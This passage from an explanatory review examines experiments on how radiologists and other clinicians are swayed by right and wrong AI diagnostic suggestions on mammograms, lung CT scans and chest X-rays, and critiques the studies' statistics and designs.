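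The shares for correct decisions add up to 104 percent, which is more than rounding can explain. The error is most likely in the 13 percent for rejecting a wrong suggestion. Radiologists made 736 decisions on breasts with a wrong suggestion and got 28 percent of them right, or about 206. Even if they had opened the suggestion every time, that would be under 12 percent of all correct decisions. If they opened it as often as they did in general, the share would be about 10 percent, and the three shares would add up to roughly 100. The shares for over-diagnosis add up to 108 percent, but they come to 101 without the three-point errors, so the researchers probably calculated the other four shares among smaller errors only.

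More than half of the under-diagnoses followed an AI suggestion that was too low, whereas over-diagnoses most often occurred when a radiologist opened a correct suggestion and gave a higher rating. The breast was benign in 87 percent of those cases. A hospital that considered only radiologists copying the AI's mistakes would overlook many of its false alarms.

But a common route is not necessarily a risky one, and there were 22 right suggestions and only four that were too high. By a rough calculation from the published shares, the radiologists scored too high after about 15 percent of the right suggestions they opened, compared with the 58 percent noted above for suggestions that were too high.

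The entries on experience deserve less weight than the rest of the table. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues point out that 74 percent of the under-diagnoses by radiologists who had not opened the suggestion came from people who had never used AI, but 71 percent of all participants had never used it. The zeros for the busiest readers are also weaker evidence than they look. Only 26 percent of participants read more than 20 mammograms a week, so those who read more than 50 must have been few, and some of the routes they never took were rare for everybody. For example, scoring too high after a suggestion that was too low happened about 28 times in the whole experiment.

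### Two ways to be right

The first and second routes in the table both end in a correct score. In the first, the radiologist opens the suggestion, which is correct, and submits the same score. This happened in every group and at every level of experience. It was more common at the ends of the range. Breasts with a true score of 2 accounted for 34 percent of these decisions and those with a 5 for 37 percent, compared with 11 percent for a 3 and 18 percent for a 4.

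In the second, the suggestion is wrong, and the radiologist opens it but still submits the right score. These readings took 89 seconds on average, ten more than the overall mean, and none involved a breast with a true score of 5. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign that radiologists can reject a wrong suggestion, especially when they study the case at length.

Other rows of the same table count against this explanation. Radiologists who accepted a suggestion that was too high took 113 seconds, longer than those who successfully rejected a wrong one. Radiologists who wrongly overruled a right suggestion also took longer than average, 95 seconds when they went above it and 82 when they went below. Radiologists may simply have taken longer on difficult mammograms, or on ones where they disagreed with the AI.

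Reading time was also recorded for the whole mammogram, not for each breast. In all eight mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the suggestion for the other breast was right, so it is impossible to tell which breast took the extra ten seconds. Reading times varied widely anyway, with a standard deviation of 71 seconds.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report that accuracy was significantly higher on mammograms that took longer than average. This seems to conflict with the averages calculated from the times in the table, which are about 93 seconds for over-diagnosed decisions and 75 for correct ones. Perhaps a few very long readings raised the averages for the errors. These figures give a hospital no reason to expect fewer mistakes if it told its radiologists to spend ten more seconds on each film.

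There is a more basic problem with treating these as two ways of deciding. A radiologist might always score the breast herself, open the suggestion out of curiosity and keep her own score. She would appear in the first row of the table when she and the suggestion were both right, and in the second when she was right and the suggestion was wrong, even though she decided the same way both times. A colleague who copies every suggestion would also appear in the first row whenever the suggestion was right, although he decides differently.

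The researchers thus defined their pathways partly by outcome. A radiologist can't choose to "reject a wrong suggestion", since she doesn't know that it is wrong, but she can choose to score the breast before opening anything or to look at the heatmap first. To find out which habits lead to better decisions, researchers would have to group the readings by such choices and compare accuracy. The article reports how often each order of opening occurred, but not how often each led to a correct score.

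### What the experiment can support

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues claim that radiologists' diagnoses follow both right and wrong suggestions, and that explanations and videos do little to overcome this influence. They also say their results confirm earlier research in which algorithmic suggestions reduced accuracy. "Follow" is a fair description of the pattern. But whether suggestions reduce accuracy depends on how the same radiologists would have done without them, and no group in this experiment worked without them. The only decisions made without a suggestion came from readings in which the radiologist chose not to open it. Because the radiologists made that choice themselves, these readings can't show how the others would have gone without the AI. We therefore can't count the decisions the AI corrected and those it made wrong, or soundly estimate its average treatment effect.

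The gap between 78 and 28 percent doesn't show how much the suggestions changed accuracy, because the two figures come from different breasts. All 92 radiologists saw the same wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts. If those breasts were harder to score than the other 22, accuracy on them would have been lower even without a suggestion. More radiologists would not have helped, since they would all have read the same eight. The researchers could have solved the problem by showing half the radiologists a right suggestion and the other half a wrong one for the same breast. A third group, given no suggestion, would have shown how well radiologists score the same breasts unaided.

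Software often errs on the same cases that people find hard. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which ten readers first worked unaided and correctly cleared only 21 percent of the normal cases that a commercial AI had wrongly flagged. On cancers the AI had missed, though, their sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent once they saw its output. The errors in the click study were invented, so they weren't necessarily on breasts that are hard to read, but the article doesn't explain how the researchers picked the eight.

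The strongest evidence of influence in the click study is that the radiologists' errors matched the suggestions in size and direction. The largest average errors were on the two breasts where the suggestion was off by two points. The researchers count a match on six of seven breasts with wrong suggestions, though their own description of the design has eight. Some of this agreement would have occurred anyway, because most of the over-diagnoses that followed a suggestion that was too high were on breasts with a true score of 2, for which three of the four possible wrong scores are too high. The suggestions probably still changed many decisions, but how many is unknown, and the 50-point gap is not an estimate of that number.

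Several of the same researchers found a similar gap in a related experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues). They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI on 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experience mattered here, unlike in the click study. Perhaps the larger number of mammograms made the difference easier to detect. These radiologists also had a suggestion on every mammogram, so this gap has the same weakness as the first.

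The click study better supports the argument that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues started from, that input and outcome alone are not enough. The logs show that radiologists who opened the same wrong suggestion scored the breast correctly, erred in the same direction as the AI, or occasionally erred in the opposite direction. Some radiologists reached the right score after looking at the AI's suggestion, and others reached it without looking. The researchers did not test whether knowing how a radiologist reached a score helps to predict or improve her next decision.

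The logs would have been much more informative if they had included each reader's first answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists scored 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later, they scored them again while viewing a commercial AI's output and their own first answers. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 percent, but the trainees had changed 216 of their 2,230 scores. Of those changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away.

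The changes tended to agree with the AI's assessment. When the AI had found nothing, 67 of 79 changes were downward, and when it indicated high suspicion, 63 of 66 were upward. No trainee did the second reading without AI, so the trainees may have made some of these changes anyway.

Cîrlig and colleagues also asked the trainees to choose one of three reasons for each change. For 79 of the 216 changed scores, the trainees said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for 70 they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The other 67 had some other or unclear reason. In another 325 readings, the trainees kept their score and changed only their confidence in it, and for 271 of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. A log of clicks would not distinguish a trainee who went back and found the lesion from one who simply trusted the AI.

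## Doctors who thought aloud while reading lung scans

Jussupow and colleagues asked 68 novices and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud while diagnosing lung patients with AI. From the recordings, they described five patterns in how doctors respond to an AI suggestion. Several of these patterns lead doctors to reject wrong suggestions equally well, but most of those patterns would also lead them to reject correct ones.

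### Three patients, one wrong suggestion

The participants had to decide whether a patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that limits airflow. Doctors usually diagnose it with breathing tests. Jussupow and colleagues had built software that predicts the results of those tests from a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows the lungs in cross-section. This was a new way to diagnose COPD, so the participants had little routine to rely on.

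Each participant diagnosed three real patients, two with COPD and one healthy, whom a radiologist and a lung specialist had chosen as clear cases. For the first patient, the screen showed only the scan. For the other two, it also showed a table of values predicted from the scan, such as the density of the lung tissue, and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers made up these recommendations, one right and one wrong in random order, although they had introduced the AI as 90 percent accurate. The scan and the table always pointed to the right diagnosis, so participants could have caught the wrong recommendation by checking it against them.

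The main experiment had 47 novices, 26 of them medical students and 21 of them doctors with six months to a year of clinical experience. The researchers wanted mistakes to explain, and they picked novices partly because they expected them to make more. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often practising radiologists would go wrong.

| Participants | Scan only | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
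|---|---|---|---|
| 26 novices without clinical experience | 80.8% | 87.0% | 45.8% |
| 21 novices with clinical experience | 71.4% | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| All 47 novices | 76.6% | 90.5% | 54.5% |
| 12 experienced radiologists | 83.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The novices' figures leave out eight decisions in which the participant reported not seeing the suggestion. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people react to suggestions, but a trial of the software's average effect would have to count them.

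Novices did 36 points worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap (p < 0.001). Harder patients are also a poor explanation, because the patient who came with the wrong suggestion varied at random, unlike in the mammogram click study, where every radiologist saw the wrong suggestions on the same breasts.

The scan-only column is a weaker baseline because doctors always read that patient first, without the table of values. Novices may have done better on the next two patients partly because they had practised and had more information. If so, the right suggestion raised their accuracy by less than the apparent 14 points, and the wrong one lowered it by more than the apparent 22. Novices were right 72 percent of the time across both kinds of suggestion, but that average depends on the researchers' decision to make half the suggestions wrong.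 Jussupow and colleagues calculate that it would be about 87 percent if nine in ten suggestions were right.

The study found no link between novices' clinical experience and how often they were right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although those with some experience were right 65 percent of the time and those without it 46 percent. With only 44 novices in the comparison, chance could easily produce a difference that large, but the test could also easily miss a real one.

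A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did find a difference between experience levels. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only a few readers, so one unusual reader could have shifted its figures a lot.

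### From recordings to patterns

In the think-aloud method, people say what goes through their minds as they work. Jussupow and colleagues let participants practise on a training task, then filmed them during the diagnoses and transcribed everything they said. Each diagnosis took about two and a half minutes. After each patient, participants rated their confidence and satisfaction, and at the end they described in an interview how they had dealt with the AI. Talking may change how people decide, but it gave the researchers far more information than the final answers alone.

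Two researchers then labelled every sentence that contained a new step in the reasoning. Some of their labels came from naturalistic decision making, a theory that people quickly form a first interpretation of a situation, called a *frame*, and reconsider it if something doesn't fit. A participant who said "there's definitely COPD" was building a frame. One who remarked that the tool disagreed with her had detected a problem, and could then keep her frame or change it.

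The researchers drew the remaining labels, which concern metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), from the transcripts. *Self-monitoring* is a doctor's assessment of her own performance. She may ask whether she is good at this kind of diagnosis, or check her reasoning about this patient. *System-monitoring* is her assessment of the AI. She may ask how reliable it is in general, or why it made its recommendation for this patient. One participant thought it "would be stupid not to believe" software that had learned the task. The researchers also labelled attempts to steer the process, as when a participant tried not to look at the suggestion to avoid getting distracted.

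The researchers compared the sequences of labels, consulted the ratings, interviews and videos, and identified five patterns, three of which have two variants. Because they found the patterns in these transcripts, they can't use the same transcripts to test them. Most of the patterns also appeared in their two smaller samples, which provides some check.

### When the suggestion matched the first impression

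Participants whose first impression matched the AI's suggestion usually kept that impression after a brief look at the data. Jussupow and colleagues call this *confirmation*. They call it data-based if the participant formed the impression from the scan and the table, and AI-based if she took it from the suggestion.

Participant 31 is the paper's example of AI-based confirmation. The patient was healthy, but the AI's suggestion was "COPD". Participant 31 noticed that the base of the lungs looked fairly normal and that there was much less abnormal tissue than in the previous patient, but still diagnosed COPD, only less acute. Participant 31 remarked that this patient would have been harder to diagnose without the AI's support.

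Of the 44 novices who received a wrong suggestion, 20 gave a wrong diagnosis. Eight of the 44 had a first impression that matched the suggestion, so confirmation may explain up to eight of the mistakes. The other 36 first formed the right diagnosis. If the eight kept their first impression, as the confirmation pattern implies, the remaining 12 mistakes came from novices who had been right and changed their minds.

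Doctors' first impressions were right about equally often whether the AI's suggestion was right (81 percent) or wrong (82 percent), which suggests that the AI mainly influenced them later. But the suggestion was on the screen from the start, so it may have affected their first impressions too, and the researchers had to infer those impressions from what the doctors said.

### When the two disagreed

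Jussupow and colleagues divide a doctor's response to disagreement with the AI into two stages. In the first, the *belief conflict*, she compares her confidence in her own ability with her confidence in the AI. If one is clearly stronger, she decides without looking at the data again. Otherwise, she enters the second stage, the *validation conflict*, and goes back to the data to find out who is right.

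The researchers call deciding on belief alone *belief conformity*. It can lead a doctor to agree or disagree with the AI. Participant 12 noted that the AI recommended "NO COPD", said "I'd still say it is COPD" and gave no reason. The researchers describe this as ignoring the AI, but that judgement is based partly on the lack of a stated reason, and Participant 12 may have had one without saying it.

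Participant 20, by contrast, favoured the AI. After looking at several pieces of information, she correctly concluded that the patient had COPD. Then she noticed that the suggestion was "NO COPD". She wondered how accurate she and the tool were, said that in a clinic she would ask an expert, and settled on "NO COPD" without checking the data again. In the interview she recalled asking herself "who's right now, me or the tool?" Half of the participants who followed this pattern said they would have liked to ask a human expert.

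Her choice made some sense given what the researchers had told her. Novices working from the scan alone were right about 77 percent of the time, and the AI was supposedly right 90 percent of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, then in 1,000 cases the AI will be right and the novice wrong about 211 times, and the reverse will happen about 77 times. A novice who always deferred to the AI would therefore be right in 73 percent of their disagreements. Participant 20's mistake was to rely on the AI's overall accuracy instead of using the scan and the table, which could have settled the matter.

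Participants who did go back to the data often examined only their own reasoning or only the AI's suggestion. In *self-justification*, a doctor retraces her reasoning, usually with the same information as before, and pays little attention to why the AI might have reached a different result. She tends to keep her original conclusion. In *system-justification*, she concentrates on the AI and looks either for data that support its suggestion or for a fault that would explain it away.

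Participant 17 decided that one value in the table, a lung density of −635, did not fit with the others and had probably caused the AI's wrong suggestion. Participant 22 supposed that the software had received a badly rendered picture. Both were right to reject the suggestion, but their explanations were wrong, because the picture had no rendering errors and every value in the table agreed with the true diagnosis.

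In *active consideration*, a doctor checks both her own reasoning and the AI's. Participant 18 had concluded from the table that the patient had COPD when she noticed that the AI's suggestion was "NO COPD". She said she had deliberately made her diagnosis without looking at the suggestion. She then compared this scan with the previous one, conceded that the air pockets were less obvious, went through the images again from top to bottom and kept her diagnosis.

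### One participant, two patterns

Participant 11 appears in the article under two different patterns. For one patient, the AI correctly suggested COPD. He mentioned the suggestion before looking at the scan. He then saw large areas of dark tissue, judged the lung density much too low, and read in the table that 46 percent of the lung had abnormally low density. He said he would have called it COPD already, and the suggestion agreed.

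The researchers classify this as data-based confirmation, mostly because of that remark. But he had read the suggestion before he looked at anything else, so it may have influenced what he saw. The two kinds of confirmation are hard to tell apart when the suggestion is on the screen from the beginning.

For another patient, the AI's suggestion of "NO COPD" was wrong. Participant 11 had already listed several signs of COPD when he noticed the suggestion, and he saw that the share of low-density lung was higher than in a healthy person. He looked for a diagnosis that would fit both the suggestion and the scan, rather than doubting the suggestion. He settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD but does not prove that a patient has it. His answer was "pulmonary emphysema rather than COPD", which in a hospital could have left the patient without treatment. The researchers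 classify this as supporting the AI.

He examined the data both times, but a record of final answers would show only that he agreed with the AI, just as it would for someone who copied every suggestion. With the second patient, the extra examination didn't help, because he used it to make the data fit the suggestion. His case also shows that the patterns describe decisions, not types of people.

### What each pattern yields

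When there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who disagrees with the AI's suggestion is right exactly when the suggestion is wrong. The results of most patterns follow from this.

| Pattern | What the doctor does | Result if the suggestion is right | Result if the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation**, data-based | Forms a view from the data and finds that the suggestion matches | Right | Wrong |
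| **Confirmation**, AI-based | Takes her view from the suggestion | Right | Wrong |
| **Belief conformity**, ignoring the AI | Keeps her view without checking | Wrong | Right |
| **Belief conformity**, favouring the AI | Gives up her view without checking | Right | Wrong |
| **Self-justification** | Rechecks only her own reasoning | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| **System-justification**, supporting the AI | Looks for data that fit the suggestion | Usually right | Usually wrong |
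| **System-justification**, explaining away | Looks for a fault in the AI | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| **Active consideration** | Rechecks both sides | Usually right | Usually right |

Doctors who ignore the AI, justify their own view, explain the suggestion away or consider both sides will all tend to reject a wrong suggestion. If researchers tested them only with wrong suggestions, all four groups would seem to have good judgement. But only the doctor who considers both sides is likely to accept a right suggestion when her first view is wrong. If a hospital trained its doctors to be more sceptical, they might accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones that would have corrected their mistakes. The hospital would not notice this loss if it counted only how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

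A similar exchange may occur in breast screening, where two readers often judge each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 versus 85.0 percent), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

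By the same reasoning as before, four of the eight novices who disagreed with a right suggestion ended up accepting it, compared with 12 of the 36 who disagreed with a wrong one. They may have been somewhat more likely to change their minds when the suggestion was right, but eight people are too few to tell.

Active consideration looks best in the table, and Jussupow and colleagues conclude that it is the only pattern that works whether the suggestion is right or wrong. That is plausible for the patients they chose. The scan and every tabulated value pointed to the right answer, so a doctor who considered all of it with an open mind was likely to find that answer. With an ambiguous scan, a doctor could weigh both sides just as carefully and still be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that active consideration takes more time and effort, which busy doctors may not have for every patient.

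A doctor's confidence is not much help in recognising when they have explained away the AI's suggestion. Participants who did this gave mistaken explanations, but were about as confident as those who actively considered the suggestion (mean ratings of 3.34 and 3.30). Those who favoured the AI were the least confident, at 1.81. The researchers used these ratings when defining the patterns, so the comparison is partly circular.

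Novices often favoured the AI, whether or not they had clinical experience. Self-justification was also common among those without clinical experience, but few of them looked into the AI's reasoning or considered both sides. Novices with clinical experience did these two things more often. When they made a wrong diagnosis, it was mainly because they had favoured or supported the AI. Novices without clinical experience went wrong mainly by favouring the AI or by adopting its suggestion at the outset.

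### Experienced radiologists, and an answer before the suggestion

Jussupow and colleagues also had another 21 novices make a diagnosis from the scan and the table before seeing the suggestion. Fewer of them than in the main group built their diagnosis on the suggestion, but many more ignored it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the main group's, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The comparison is rough because these novices were few and took part in a separate round of the study.

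The 12 experienced radiologists, who averaged about nine years of work, also ignored suggestions, including correct ones, more often than the novices in the main experiment. None took a diagnosis straight from the AI, and they considered more alternatives before deciding. When a wrong suggestion contradicted them, they checked the data more than novices did. But they were more likely to find a compromise diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the suggestion, as Participant 11 had done.

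The radiologists were as accurate with a right suggestion as without any, as you would expect if they ignored the AI. But eight of the 12 had given a diagnosis before they saw the suggestion, and novices who did so also ignored the AI more. We can't tell from these results how much of the radiologists' behaviour came from experience and how much from the order of the screens. None of the differences in accuracy between the radiologists and the novices was significant.

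### Does it help to answer first?

The evidence suggests that asking doctors for an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, in order to protect their judgement, often makes them less responsive to right suggestions as well as wrong ones. As a result, final accuracy changes little.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight saw it only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise. The output was a confidence score for each finding, with a red flag on scores of 60 percent or higher.

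The radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71 percent of the flagged findings, and those who answered before seeing it reported 65 percent. To isolate the flag's influence, the researchers compared findings just above and just below the 60 percent threshold, because these should look about equally suspicious. At the threshold, the estimated chance that a radiologist would report a finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the first group and 11 in the second. The second group changed so few answers after seeing the flags that part of its jump probably came from the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the effect of early flags.

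The group that answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. On findings about which experts seldom disagree, this made them slightly more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94 percent against 96). Overall accuracy was 90 percent for those who answered first, 91 percent for the other group, and 94 percent for the AI alone.

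These differences are small, and so were the groups. For findings that needed urgent care, the order hardly changed how often radiologists agreed with a flag. It may have more effect on how doctors feel about the software. Those who answered first called the software useful on 17 percent of images and the others on 36 percent, though chance could explain that difference too.

A much larger experiment also found no difference in final accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care doctors and 623 lay people to see the AI's suggestion either before or after giving a first answer. The doctors named skin diseases from photographs, and the lay people distinguished melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Everyone answered twice, and those who had begun with the suggestion gave their second answer with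 it hidden, so both groups had seen the same information by then. The estimate for lay people rules out a difference of more than about 3 points, but the estimate for doctors is far less precise and allows a difference of up to 9 points.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results clear evidence for letting the clinician answer first, because more people deferred to the AI when it came first. They counted a person as deferential if she was wrong on every case that the AI got wrong. Among lay people, the share who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but this was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in those who also saw an explanation written by a language model. This amounts to about four people, because the 153 doctors were spread over eight versions of the experiment.

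The measure also works poorly for these doctors. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and each saw just two or three wrong suggestions. Most of them could have missed all of those cases without any influence from the AI and still have counted as deferential. Wrong suggestions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, but this is weak evidence that they resisted the AI, because their accuracy was already so low.

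People also do not always hold on to their first answer. In the experiment with secretly shifted recommendations that AuntMinnieEurope reported, the breast radiologists gave up a correct first answer to match a shifted recommendation in 33.9 percent of cases, almost as often as they followed one that they saw before deciding. They were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists were. This may be partly because the breast radiologists had only a single category to reconsider, while the veterinary radiologists would have had to go back through a list of 33 findings.

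Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem more like the veterinary radiologists. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI improved their performance overall, but they were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment.

In an emergency, a suggestion that comes after the first answer may come too late. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) judged whether patients in short written cases needed a blood transfusion, and the recommendation appeared after a delay. In about a third of the decisions, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. When they saw a correct recommendation, they changed 15 answers from wrong to right but changed another 15 to a wrong answer.

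## How much radiologists differ: an experiment with 140 readers and hospital records

Each participant in the lung scan study saw only two AI suggestions, too few to tell whether a particular doctor gains or loses from AI in the long run. Measuring that requires many decisions from each doctor, with and without the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such decisions from 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays.

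Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read X-rays of patients from Stanford University's hospitals under four conditions, in random order: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or with both. For each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. The AI, a model called CheXpert, also gave a probability for each finding, but it used only the X-ray.

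The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience. The researchers relied on opinion because most chest findings have no definitive test, and where a test does exist, doctors tend to order it only when a radiologist already suspects something.

### The spread of individual effects

Six researchers, including all four who ran the experiment, later analysed 140 of the radiologists individually on 15 findings. Of these, 107 read each of 60 patients once, half with AI and half without. The other 33, in Vietnam, read their 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.

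This second team measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the five experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the experts averaged 95 and the radiologist said 80, her error was 15 points. They subtracted each radiologist's average error with the AI from her average error without it, so a positive result means the AI helped her.

The effects ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. They are small partly because most of the 15 findings are rare, and a radiologist who correctly rules out a rare finding, such as a broken shoulder, has almost no error for the AI to remove. On the broader question of whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

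Luck accounts for some of this spread, since a radiologist who happens to get easier patients in her AI half will seem to benefit from the AI. The team estimated how much the effects would vary through luck alone and subtracted that from the variance they observed. They then moved each radiologist's estimate toward the group average, moving the noisiest estimates furthest. If luck had explained all the spread, this correction would have given every radiologist the same effect. Differences remained, so radiologists probably differ in how much the AI helps them.

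After the correction, the half of the radiologists who benefited most gained 0.47 points on average, while the other half lost 0.36. The team reports a tiny p-value for this difference, but that means little, because sorting people by their results always produces groups with different results. The gap of 0.83 points is more useful as a benchmark, because it is roughly what a hospital would find if it could predict perfectly which half each radiologist was in.

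The team tried to predict this from three things a hospital would know about its radiologists: whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology or had used AI tools before. They fitted a model to half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, used it to predict the effects for the other half, and then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the others gained 0.09. None of the three characteristics predicted the overall effect on its own either. The margins of error were about 0.3 points for each group, so the team could have missed a modest difference between the groups, but probably not one close to 0.83 points.

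This result and the mammogram experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists did much worse than experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, can both be true. Doctors who follow an AI closely lose more when it is wrong and gain more when it is right. If the AI is usually right, their average benefit may be no different from anyone else's.

### Why the weakest readers seem to gain most

The team showed that the AI's apparent tendency to help the weakest radiologists most was largely due to *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a simple analysis, radiologists appeared to gain another 0.3 points from using the AI for each extra point of error they made without it.

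Suppose two groups of radiologists are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI makes no difference to any of them. They read one set of patients without AI, and by chance one group has an error of 12 and the other an error of 8. They then read a second set without AI and a third set with it, and this time chance does not affect their errors.

| | Unaided error, first set | Unaided error, second set | Error with AI | Apparent gain, using first set | Apparent gain, using second set |
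|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unlucky group** | 12 | 10 | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| **Lucky group** | 8 | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 |

If a researcher uses the first set both to decide who is weak and to measure the benefit, she will conclude that AI helps weak radiologists and harms strong ones. If she uses the first set only to sort the radiologists and measures the benefit on the second set, she will correctly find no effect in either group.

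The same thing can be shown algebraically. Let *u*\* and *a*\* be a radiologist's true errors without and with the AI, and let *u* and *a* be the measured errors, where *u* = *u*\* + *e* and *e* is luck. When a researcher regresses the apparent gain, *u* − *a*, on the measured error *u*, the slope comes out as

(Cov(*u*\* − *a*\*, *u*\*) + Var(*e*)) / (Var(*u*\*) + Var(*e*)).

The Var(*e*) in the numerator makes the slope too high. If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive.

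The team avoided this by *split sampling*, measuring a radiologist's skill on some patients and the AI's effect on others. To waste as little data as possible, they left out one of the radiologist's unaided patients at a time, measured her skill on the rest and used the one left out to calculate the effect. This removes Var(*e*) from the top line but not from the bottom line, where it only makes the slope flatter. The team corrected for that separately. They could then no longer detect a relationship between a radiologist's skill and her benefit from the AI, either overall or, after allowing for having tested 15 findings, for any single finding. The researchers who claimed that prompts hindered the six most skilled mammogram readers had not split their data this way.

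The AI did not narrow the differences in accuracy between radiologists. Those who made smaller errors alone also tended to make smaller errors with the AI. When the team divided the readings into five groups by the radiologist's unaided error on other patients, from lowest to highest, the average errors with AI were 8.0, 8.6, 10.2, 12.0 and 14.9 points. Because nothing known in advance predicted who would benefit, the team suggests that hospitals may need to test each radiologist with the software on a realistic set of patients. The test would need many patients, because even 60 per radiologist gave noisy estimates.

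### What happened when the AI was wrong

The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a much better guide to its effect than anything about the radiologist.

| AI's error on the 0 to 100 scale | Average change in the radiologist's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

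Very large errors were rare, so the last row rests on 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 for the first. But each row compares readings with and without the AI on the same kind of case, which the click study could not do. The losses are therefore effects of showing the AI's prediction, not just a sign that the AI fails on hard X-rays. It is less certain that the size of the AI's error caused the size of the loss, because X-rays on which the AI makes large errors may also be ones on which radiologists are easily swayed.

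Some wrong predictions helped radiologists. They became 2.7 points more accurate when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, and 2.9 points less accurate when it was too high by the same amount. This could happen if radiologists tend to overestimate the chance of disease. Suppose the experts estimate 30 percent, a radiologist would have estimated 60 without the AI, and the AI's prediction is 5. If she lowers her estimate to 40, she is closer to the experts, even though the AI was off by 25 points.

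These patterns did not hold everywhere. For two of the 15 findings, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), radiologists benefited more from less accurate predictions. The overall pattern was also unclear when the team measured how well radiologists ranked patients with a finding above those without it.

### More accurate than most radiologists, but no help on average

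In their own analysis, Agarwal and colleagues used all 227 radiologists and focused on two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and any abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest. The detailed figures below come from the November 2025 revision of their paper, first released as a working paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The August 2026 version has the same main results but uses a different statistical method for part of the model.

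On these two findings, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but they did not become significantly more accurate on average. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

The AI's suggestions did not make radiologists more accurate on average, but their effect varied with the probability the AI gave. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20 percent, and less accurate when it put the probability at roughly 20 to 60 percent.

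Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This result is weaker, because it may partly come from regression to the mean. A radiologist who was unusually sure the first time tends to be less sure when she reads the same X-ray again, with or without the AI. The AI's prediction for an X-ray is the same every time, so the results grouped by the AI's confidence do not have this problem.

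Someone who uses probabilities correctly should never do worse on average for having more information, because she can give a useless prediction no weight. Since uncertain predictions did cause harm, the radiologists must have been combining the AI's prediction with their own opinion incorrectly.

### A model of how radiologists combine two opinions

To describe the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability. A radiologist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an opacity puts the odds at 1 to 4. Suppose the AI's output is four times as likely when an opacity is present as when it is absent, even after allowing for what she has already seen. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

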